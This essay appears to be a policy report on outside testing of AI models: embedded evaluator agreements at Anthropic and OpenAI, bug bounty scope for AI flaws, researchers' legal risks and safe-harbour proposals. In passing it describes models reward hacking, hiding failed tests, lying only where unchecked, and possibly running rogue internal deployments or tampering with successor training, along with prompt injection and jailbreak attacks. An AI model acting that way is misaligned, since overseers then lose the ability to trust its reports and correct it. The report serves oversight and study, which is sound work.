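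Charnock and colleagues think on-site work answers part of this objection, because the evaluators come to the model and the company's physical controls apply. But working on-site makes the secrecy problem worse, since someone who works in the office for months will come across plans and techniques unrelated to her assessment. The remedies Charnock and colleagues list include supervising evaluators, keeping them apart from unrelated work, and having them agree to a cooling-off period afterwards.

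Giving outsiders access to an unreleased model also takes staff time, because someone at the company has to keep the model running, answer questions and negotiate contracts. Some experiments also require more resources than most outsiders have. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the large developers could have repeated this, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its method and results over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response to their comments and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations.

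Nuclear plants, banks and meat producers also have confidential information and busy staff, and they all admit inspectors. The comparison is imperfect because the law requires them to, and because a stolen model, unlike a reactor, can be copied. Still, developers' objections mostly justify rules about how evaluators see sensitive material, and only occasionally justify refusing to show it. Contract templates and a company liaison would reduce the burden on developers, as Charnock and colleagues suggest.

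### What the final version leaves out

Deeper access would still leave large gaps if evaluators could test only the final version of a model. On September 29, 2026, Apollo Research argued that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. METR had said more generally in January 2025 that testing before public release was an inadequate way to manage risk.

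One reason for outsiders to test models before launch is that developers use them internally. Long before launch, staff may be using a model to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. A misaligned model could set up a rogue deployment, in which it runs inside the company without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor. If the developer then retired that model and launched the successor, an outsider who tests only released models would never examine the one that caused the damage.

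Training can also erase evidence of a flaw. A developer might notice a model lying about failed tasks, train it to stop, and send it to an outside evaluator, who finds no lies. The training may have removed the tendency to lie, or it may have taught the model to lie only where nobody checks. To find out which happened, the evaluator would want the checkpoints from before and after that training and a record of exactly what the developer rewarded.

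There is some evidence that behaviour shifts in this way. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises earlier joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. As that stage progressed, models could increasingly favour what the grader seemed to reward over what the user had asked for. An evaluator with only the last checkpoint could have measured the strength of this preference but not its growth.

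Much of the risk depends on controls and habits around the model that evaluators can't learn about from any version of the model itself, such as who responds to a warning and how quickly.

Apollo Research hoped to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, so it stood to gain from the conclusion, but the Hugging Face incident supports the argument. Tests of the final version are still necessary for a different purpose, because the public gets medical advice from that version.

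### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators employee-like access. More than 100 researchers and practitioners then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control, companies to bring in several organisations with different expertise, and everyone to be open about the terms. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published the same day, says that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The companies and evaluators therefore had to write their own.

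Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. The evaluators have company hardware and a workspace, and can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and with Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. In October Anthropic was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

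OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and announced four assessors. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or controls. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

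Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will begin a six-week pilot in early December to examine whether OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a fault in the task. Under the terms described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each member of the team. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and equipment.

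METR's first OpenAI project covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR would set its own priorities within that run and would have relevant checkpoints and records of what the model did in training. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, will analyse OpenAI's models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but a report written mainly for the developer isn't much of an outside check.

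Three of the agreements are specific enough to compare closely:

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, six weeks |
| Access | Nearly the same tools and systems as the company's risk-assessment team | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and records | A handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents |
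| Limits on the report | Redactions, but no veto | Redactions; company attestation for what staff say | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | Whether findings depended on redacted evidence | Effect of redactions, and any refusal to attest | Refused requests, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

The redaction terms in the METR column come from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November. The columns differ most in who has to justify a limit. Evaluators at Anthropic start with roughly the access a comparable employee has, while those at OpenAI start with a list and have to ask for anything that isn't on it.

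### What evaluators may publish

These terms are more generous than earlier ones. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025, outside testers needed written approval before publishing their research. Anything they learned from an unreleased model was confidential, as were the contract terms, so a tester might be unable to explain why her report contained so little. A year later, Apollo Research and Transluce could describe their restrictions publicly before they had found anything.

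OpenAI also changed its general position. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes principles the company published in September, which give a developer time to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes and allow the developer to request redactions. The delay makes sense when publication would teach attackers a method that still works, but it makes less sense for findings about the company's conduct, which attackers can't use.

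All three agreements in the table allow redactions, which can do much of what a veto would do. Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from METR's November assessment, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason, since the assessment was about the danger of going too fast. But METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it. Outsiders might have interpreted the evidence differently, but they can't see it.

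Apollo Research's agreement bars OpenAI from redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable. This will be awkward to enforce, because the evidence for an unfavourable finding will often be confidential too, giving OpenAI a legitimate reason to remove a paragraph it may also find embarrassing. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

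For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their most capable internal models and a range of private information. METR first wrote each company a private report containing its full argument, which the public may not have received. It wrote the public version only after the companies had approved what non-public information it could disclose.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses internally and has not released, but it cannot publish results about such models. This restriction may matter more than redaction. If the worst behaviour appears only in unreleased models, the public report would cover only the better-behaved released ones. The public would have to rely on the committee, which would know about the worse behaviour.

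In return, evaluators have gained the right to say what they couldn't assess. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. It stops readers from mistaking a gap in the evaluation for a clean result. A finding of no subversion during internal use is stronger evidence from an evaluator who searched all the records than from one who saw a tenth of them. Readers who learn that only a tenth was available can lower their confidence in the finding, but they can't find out what was in the rest.

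### A remark that the attestation rule would hold back

Apollo Research also cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

In a hypothetical case, an Apollo evaluator is investigating whether training encouraged subversion. An engineer tells her over lunch that, for three weeks, an automatic grader gave full marks to answers that concealed a failed test. He adds that the team noticed in the first week but let the run continue because restarting it would have been expensive.

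The evaluator can check part of this herself. If the training data show full marks for such answers, and later checkpoints conceal failures more often than earlier ones, she has established that training rewarded concealment. She can publish that without the engineer, subject to redactions. The log may also show that someone changed the grader on day 21, but nothing in the files shows that the team knew on day 7, because nobody wrote down the conversation in which they decided to carry on.

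She asks OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account, and OpenAI declines. She can now report that training rewarded concealment for three weeks and that the company would not attest to a statement about how its staff responded. The public learns about a technical mistake that was later corrected, but not about the more worrying finding that the team knowingly left it in place.

OpenAI has fair reasons for the rule. The engineer might be wrong, or repeating gossip about another team, and an official statement is better evidence than a remark over lunch. Staff may also speak more freely if they don't expect to be quoted in a report, particularly so soon after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. But the rule is most limiting for facts about who knew what and when, because these often aren't recorded anywhere else. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer give the evaluator specific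 reasons whenever it denies her information. Requiring reasons here too would help her tell whether OpenAI refused because the engineer was mistaken or because he was right.

### Whether the pilots meet Altman's pledge

Altman pledged on September 12 that independent evaluators would have employee-like access to OpenAI's internal systems, and critics think the company has given them less than that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale. She objected that the assessors' access had a very narrow scope, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none had access to Slack, which staff use to message one another. Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team,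 the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

OpenAI replied that this is a first phase. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, wrote that these assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen for their importance to timely safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluation had no standards yet, that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list.

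The pilots clearly fall short of the standard that Charnock and colleagues propose, which is parity with staff who do similar risk assessments. OpenAI could argue that "employee-like" access allows for some limits, since no employee sees everything and a junior engineer can't see all of the company's training secrets. But it is hard to think of a researcher at OpenAI who, like the evaluators, needs permission to discuss work with most of her colleagues and can't read the company's messages.

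Transluce, one of the participants, agrees, writing that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce had just agreed to join the project and had no obvious reason to play it down.

So the pilots don't fulfil the pledge, though OpenAI may yet do so. It plans a fuller assessment with Transluce in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but the two have not agreed on the details. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and the questions they will study, but he noticed that OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He suspects that the company is retreating from the pledge and hopes he is wrong. The 2027 terms should show whether he is, especially if they include Slack.

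### When access produces evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the problem of how to make sure that evaluators' access to a company's operations leads to useful results. This problem would remain even if OpenAI gave every evaluator a staff pass and a Slack account.

An observation is evidence for a claim only if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. Suppose an evaluator spends six weeks inside a company, reads 2,000 transcripts and finds no deception. If she drew them at random from all internal use, and would recognise deception when she saw it, this is decent evidence that deception is rare. If the company picked the transcripts, she might have found no deception even if the model was deceptive. She worked inside the company and would report the same finding in both cases, so readers can't tell how strong the evidence is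 unless she explains how she got the transcripts.

Having a specific claim to test helps evaluators. OpenAI's September principles define a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, stated with its conditions, assumptions and limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' claims. The four claims in Apollo's pilot with OpenAI follow this pattern, and readers will be able to tell whether each one held up when tested.

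METR's review of Anthropic's August report shows how a definite claim and private access work together. METR could compare the private data with Anthropic's early-warning threshold instead of having to accept Anthropic's claim without checking it. Without the threshold, the data might have given METR little more than an impression that the company was moving quickly.

However, if the developer writes all the claims, the claims will leave out whatever the developer has overlooked, as its briefs to red teamers do. METR's freedom to choose its own priorities within OpenAI's training run is therefore valuable, even though OpenAI chose the run.

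Apollo Research adds that evaluators need enough resources, and that their findings must carry weight in decisions about development. There is some precedent for findings having an effect. After METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the public version, though a report is easier to change than a training run. Charnock and colleagues want each developer to make a senior employee formally accountable for responding to evaluators, and to publish which recommendations it will adopt and its progress on them.

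## How uninvited researchers report flaws, and the legal risk they run

An uninvited researcher usually knows nobody inside the company. Suppose a nurse trying out a pharmacy's chatbot at home notices that if she says she is a doctor, it recommends a dose of a common painkiller high enough to damage a patient's liver. The pharmacy bought the chatbot from a small software company, which built it on a large developer's model. She has to work out which of the three to tell, find an address, and persuade a stranger that the problem is real. She may also have broken the terms of use by lying about her job.

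### Finding an address

The Edinburgh study of AI vendors gives some idea of her chances. Piao and colleagues merged product lists in nine AI categories from Gartner, a market research firm, into a list of 264 companies. They left out businesses that merely put a chatbot on their website, which would exclude the pharmacy but not the software company. For each company, they searched bug bounty platforms, the web, the company's own site and security.txt files, in which website owners can explain how to report a security problem.

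The team found no way to report flaws at 96 of the companies, or 36%. Another 8% gave little more than a contact address, and 16% had a policy for accepting reports but paid nothing. The remaining 40% ran bug bounties, though ten of these were private and open only to invited researchers. The team may have missed a few addresses, but it checked at least three places for each company, and someone reporting a flaw is unlikely to search more thoroughly.

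Companies that make AI models were much more likely than the rest to have a reporting channel. Only 8% had none, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms, whose products may be harder for strangers to attack. The nurse can therefore probably find an address for the large developer, whose model may or may not be at fault. She is less likely to find one for the software company, which could change the chatbot's instructions that afternoon.

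### Whether the flaw counts

Next she has to check the scope, meaning the products and kinds of flaw that a company will consider. Piao and colleagues divided the 168 policies they found into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and legal protection. Only 48 companies, 18% of the full sample, mentioned AI flaws. Two researchers independently classified the same 100 of the 422 passages taken from those companies' policies. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. One researcher then classified the rest.

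The table shows how often policies put some common kinds of flaw in or out of scope. Prompt injection means slipping instructions into a model's input, for example in an email it has to summarise. Model extraction means copying or stealing the model.

| Kind of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Security breaches, such as seeing another customer's data | 29 | 3 | 91% |
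| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages are shares of the mentions in policies, not of all vendors. The 27% for jailbreaks comes from three mentions out of eleven, so two or three companies could change it substantially by revising their policies. (For hallucinations, the study's introduction gives 17%, but its table shows one mention in seven, or about 14%.) The overall pattern is clearer than any single percentage. Companies accept reports of flaws that break a familiar security rule, whether or not AI is involved, but are more reluctant to accept complaints about what the model wrote.

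This is a problem for the nurse, who found a jailbreak, a harmful output or both. Only 5% of the 264 vendors explicitly accept reports about discriminatory, toxic or false content, although such content appears in a large share of publicly recorded incidents.

A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had such a policy but had still fixed a flaw that let attackers run their own code through prompt injection. Piao and colleagues counted 115 companies with policies that don't mention AI. Only seven companies with a reporting channel rejected AI reports outright, and one of them, the bank Nubank, called its exclusion temporary.

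### Are the vendors' reasons any good?

Google gives two reasons for rejecting jailbreak reports. One is that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. This is reasonable if someone has tricked a chatbot into swearing at him, but much weaker if he has obtained instructions for a fraud, which would harm other people. The painkiller flaw falls between these cases, because a user who lies to the chatbot mostly endangers herself, but she may also be looking up a dose for her child.

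Google's other reason is that a complete fix may be impossible. OpenAI has likewise argued that a model's safety problems are not standalone flaws that it can fix directly. Both companies are right that no engineer can simply delete the line that makes a model recommend too much painkiller, but a company that knows about the problem can filter answers about doses, retrain the model, or stop offering the chatbot for medical questions. It can do none of these without first learning of the problem. Anthropic has expanded its bounty to cover attacks on its safeguards, so at least one large developer thinks such reports are worth paying for.

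The difficulty of repair is a better argument against paying for every successful prompt. If a company paid $500 for each one, people could keep rewording the same jailbreak until the money ran out. The company could instead pay only for methods that work across many different requests, and still accept other reports without payment.

Five vendors exclude AI flaws that researchers cannot reliably reproduce. Engineers need something they can test, but a model may give a different answer each time, so a real flaw can easily fail to appear. If the chatbot recommends the dangerous dose in 2% of conversations, an engineer who tries the nurse's prompt 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need 149 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once. A company could ask for a failure rate and the number of attempts, rather than a prompt that works every time.

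Other vendors dismiss reports because the model is behaving as expected, or because the flaw has no measurable effect on security. Expected behaviour can still be dangerous. The lack of a security effect is a sensible reason for the security team to pass a report to someone else, but only if the company has someone else to handle it. Eight companies, including OpenAI and GitHub, have a separate form or address for AI problems, though they pay nothing for reports sent there. Piao and colleagues suggest finding out which department receives such reports, since it is not obvious who could act on them.

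The study covers what companies wrote up to August 2025, but not how they treated the people who wrote to them. Its sample also leans towards established companies. Smaller companies that build on models bought from others, like the one that sold the pharmacy its chatbot, may well be harder to reach.

### After the report goes in

Once the nurse has sent her report, someone has to triage it. Among the policies that mentioned AI, 65% included some commitment about response times, compared with 31% of the others. The commitments ranged from replying within 90 days to replying as soon as possible. Under either one, the chatbot could still be giving out doses while the nurse waits for a reply.

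Piao and colleagues found published rewards for AI flaws at only 33 companies. Twenty used the same scale for AI and conventional flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the most severe conventional flaw. These rewards might influence which targets a professional bounty hunter chooses, but the nurse would presumably be satisfied with a reply and no payment.

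The chain of suppliers causes the most trouble when a flaw needs fixing. The software company can't fix the developer's model and may not routinely pass reports on. If the nurse writes to the developer directly, its staff may reasonably reply that the software company's instructions caused the problem, and she can't check because she can see neither the instructions nor the model. Every other product built on the same model may have the same flaw.

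Piao and colleagues recommend that a company building on someone else's model either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or say whose model it uses and where to report problems with it. If a report is forwarded, the developer might take action against a researcher it has never dealt with. GitHub, which hosts software projects, guards against this by passing on the substance of a report only after it has told the researcher and the other company has promised not to take legal action against her. It shares her name only with her written permission.

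An uninvited researcher whose report has stalled can still publish. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier team that told the makers of several commercial language systems that invisible characters in a text could fool their systems. The team received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time. In conventional security work, researchers usually agree to wait about 90 days before publishing, which gives the company a reason to hurry. A fixed date is even more useful for AI flaws, because a researcher who agrees to wait for a repair can never publish if the company says it cannot fully repair its model. Yet only 56% of the policies that mentioned AI had a section on disclosure.

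### What a company can do to the researcher

The most likely penalty is a ban. Terms of service generally forbid users from seeking the kinds of output that safety researchers look for, and the company can close the account of anyone who does. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compares the policies of seven developers and reports known suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with Midjourney suspending researchers most often.

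One of those banned was an artist who had found what he called a visual plagiarism problem in Midjourney's image generator. The company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. He soon lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and because Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses, he could not easily open another account. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies.

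If a researcher uses the same account for other work, a ban stops that work too. Longpre and colleagues describe people who tested milder attacks than the ones they thought important, or who shared their findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, so it can't show how common such caution is. It also leaves out people who never started because of the rules.

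Researchers have more to fear from lawsuits. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows companies to sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Lawyers can argue about whether a cleverly worded prompt does either. OpenAI made a similar argument when The New York Times sued it over copyright, seeking to have the case dismissed and alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

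Breaking the same law can also be a crime. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, which it defined as testing for, investigating or correcting a security flaw while taking care to avoid harm. A biased or medically dangerous answer may not count as a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bug bounty platform HackerOne, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). The policy also doesn't prevent a company from suing.

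### The copyright exemption that failed

Copyright law adds another risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. An exemption for good-faith security research already exists.

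In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a Section 1201 exemption that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI to study its biases. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023), the exemption would also have covered sharing the results and methods. The proposal grew to cover research into the trustworthiness of AI more generally. NTIA, the telecommunications agency, supported an exemption modelled on the one for security research.

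The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian followed her advice in October 2024. Her main reason, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, was that the harms researchers described came from "third-party control of online platforms" rather than from Section 1201. She thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to deal with them. Her office also saw too little evidence that Section 1201 was deterring researchers, HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* reports.

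Although the researchers lost, the Copyright Office explained that common AI research techniques do not in themselves violate Section 1201. The Hacking Policy Council, a group that lobbies for security research, had repeatedly requested this clarification, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasoning good news because of it. *Advocacy and Activism*, a list of policy work on security research, names three of the techniques: prompt injection, jailbreaking and getting round rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send.

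Perlmutter's main point seems right, since an exemption from Section 1201 would not have restored the banned artist's account or stopped a company from suing over its terms of service. But some research takes more than clever prompts. A researcher who has to bypass a technical access control to examine a model still has to qualify for the security exemption, which may not cover a study of bias.

The next round of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. On October 28, 2026, the Copyright Office announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption, including the one for security research, except the one for repairing medical devices, which will go through a full review (Gayed, 2026, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*). The office sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. The classes Gayed names cover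 captions, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair, and none of them covers AI research. Supporters have until December 7, 2026, to submit evidence, opponents until February 22, 2027, and anyone replying until March 22, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*.

### A proposed bargain

Companies can promise not to sue or ban researchers without waiting for the law to change. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies offer a legal safe harbour, which would protect researchers from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect them from bans.

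Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under the DMCA, and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

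Under the technical safe harbour, which covers researchers' accounts, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, and would not restrict research merely because it was against the company's interests. It would also run an access programme with independent review of proposals, offer a transparent appeal to anyone it suspended, and restore the accounts of those found to be doing honest research.

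In return, researchers would have to test only systems within scope, report flaws promptly, and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They could not disrupt services, destroy data or search for other people's information. A researcher who came across such information would have to stop testing, report it immediately and delete any copies. Researchers could still try to produce outputs that the company's usage policy forbids, which ordinary security schemes often don't allow.

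Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not gain the protection just by calling themselves researchers, because it depends on what a person did. A fraudster who uses a jailbreak to write scam emails has broken the rules and could not claim it. This test works better for lawsuits than for account bans. A court can review the evidence afterward, but a company has to decide whether to block a suspicious account while the suspicious requests are still arriving.

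Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to handle this. Universities or other trusted organisations could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of the researchers' accounts. Alternatively, the company could make its decisions as usual and let an independent body help review appeals. Approval in advance would suit an academic with a planned study, but the nurse would need the appeal because she didn't know she was doing research until she saw the dose.

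The company's promise also can't protect anyone from prosecution, however it is worded. In some places, producing certain images is a crime even if the purpose is to test a safeguard. Longpre and colleagues want governments to provide guidance on such tests and, where appropriate, legal protection.

Under the proposal, a company also should not be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024 both Anthropic and Meta reserved that decision for themselves. A researcher who relies on such a company's promise of protection can lose it if she annoys the company, and reporting a flaw may well do so.

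### What companies have adopted

OpenAI acted first, adding academic research on model safety to its safe harbour after seeing a draft of the proposal, but did not make entirely clear which activities were protected. Nearly a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

In January 2026 HackerOne introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers could adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance adds that a company should not decide on its own whether a researcher acted in good faith, or withdraw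 the protection afterwards. If the company and the researcher can't agree, they should look to established good practice.

This promise comes close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal but does less to protect researchers' accounts. An exemption from some terms of service may prevent a ban, but HackerOne describes no appeals process for researchers who are banned anyway. Adopting the promise also doesn't widen a programme's scope, so a company can display the badge for AI research while still listing jailbreaks as out of scope.

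The promise applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the nurse's software company adopted it, she would be safe from that company but not from the developer whose model she had also been testing. The software company would have to support her if the developer brought a claim, but a small company might not be much help against a large one.

HackerOne's older safe harbour, for conventional security research, applies to new programmes unless they opt out, but companies have to opt in to the one for AI research. When HackerOne announced the AI version, it named several customers, including Anthropic, but did not say that any of them had adopted it.

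Companies that write their own promises to researchers word them differently, and small differences could matter. The Justice Department's definition of good faith requires researchers to avoid harming individuals or the public. IBM (2025) adds "and IBM" to that list. This presumably means IBM's computers, but a cautious researcher might wonder whether it includes IBM's reputation. GitHub promises not to take civil or criminal action, or notify the police, over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty rules.

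Anthropic says in its disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, that it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But the policy defines good faith narrowly, as testing for the sole purpose of finding a reportable vulnerability, and lets researchers do only the minimum needed to prove that one exists. Those terms suit someone who finds an open database but are harder to apply to a safety researcher, who may need thousands of prompts to show how often a model does something harmful.

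### Cathedral and Anthropic

A dispute in October 2026 was over what counts as the minimum. Cathedral, a start-up founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, sells AI security tools to companies and the government. Working under Anthropic's bug bounty, Cathedral's AI agents found a way into some of Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. The flaws were in other companies' business software that Anthropic used for sales and administration, not in Claude. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives both sides' accounts. It draws on The Washington Post, which had read a draft of Cathedral's report.

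Cathedral said its researchers reached meeting notes, details of salaries and job offers, and staff messages about advanced models. It considered this a warning to American companies, because weaknesses in ordinary office software had exposed one of the country's most sensitive technology firms. It said the researchers had followed good practice and kept their access to data to an absolute minimum.

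Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, where they reached some business contact details and basic account records. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with its models, the models' weights or its AI systems' code. It also said Cathedral had spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the outside products. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access that day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking some of the bounty's rules, and not fully disclosing what it had done inside the systems.

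Cathedral had clearly found a flaw worth reporting. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the newspaper's request and called the problem significant. He thought the risk from connected outside software was common and hard to manage, but that Anthropic could have managed it better. His assessment doesn't settle whether the researchers behaved properly.

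Opening one harmless record would have been enough to prove that the path existed. Cathedral could argue that it had to look further to show how serious the problem was, since access to everyone's salary matters more than access to a lunch menu. That is a reasonable argument for checking which kinds of records were within reach, but a weak one for reading many of them. The public accounts don't establish how many records the researchers opened or whether they kept copies. Longpre and colleagues proposed rules that would have required the researchers to stop as soon as they saw confidential data belonging to others.

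Anthropic can authorise people to attack its own systems, but not the other companies' products that Cathedral went through. A careful researcher would ask before following a path into another company's product.

Anthropic's most serious accusation is that Cathedral did not disclose everything it did. A company that doesn't know which systems a tester entered can't be sure it has closed every way in, and it may have to treat the testing as an ordinary break-in. If the accusation is true, Cathedral went beyond good-faith testing, however valuable its discovery was. Both companies have reasons to slant their accounts, since Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack and Anthropic would like the intrusion to seem minor. Activity logs could settle most of the disagreement, but no independent body is responsible for examining them.

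## Why developers invite outside testing and why they restrict it

Anthropic's bug bounty had more or less invited the intrusion that the company later complained about. Other large developers similarly want outsiders to find flaws, but would like to choose who tests, when they test and what happens to the results. This needn't be hypocritical, because outside testing both helps and hurts a developer, and developers impose many of the restrictions to get the benefits without the harm.

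### What a developer gains

Finding a flaw in testing before launch can spare a company the refunds, lawsuits and bad press that may follow if customers find it, leaving only the engineering time needed to fix it. OpenAI also says that outside assessment guards against "self-confirmation", a team's tendency to find what it expected to find.

Outsiders are also a cheap source of expertise. In an answer published in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes working with more than 100 external red teamers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them, before it launched GPT-4o. They tested versions of the model from different stages of training over several months. If a company hired permanent staff to cover all those languages, most of them would have little to do between launches.

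Developers invite outside testing partly to make their safety claims credible. Customers and regulators can't inspect a closed model, and a developer can say it has tested a model extensively whether or not the model is safe. An outside test is persuasive only if it could have produced a bad result and the public would have heard about it. OpenAI pays its assessors, though some decline the money, and it never makes payment depend on the results. But its 2025 contracts also required assessors to get its approval before publishing. Such a requirement protects a developer from bad publicity, but it also makes a favourable report less convincing.

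### What a developer risks

Testers need time with a nearly final version of a model, which exists only shortly before launch. In 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, a safety executive at OpenAI, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". He may be right, but automation helps most with tests that somebody has already designed.

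Outside testing risks bad publicity as well as leaks. A developer that invites testers and publishes what they find will get embarrassing headlines that a more secretive rival avoids. Readers may conclude that the more open developer has the worse model.

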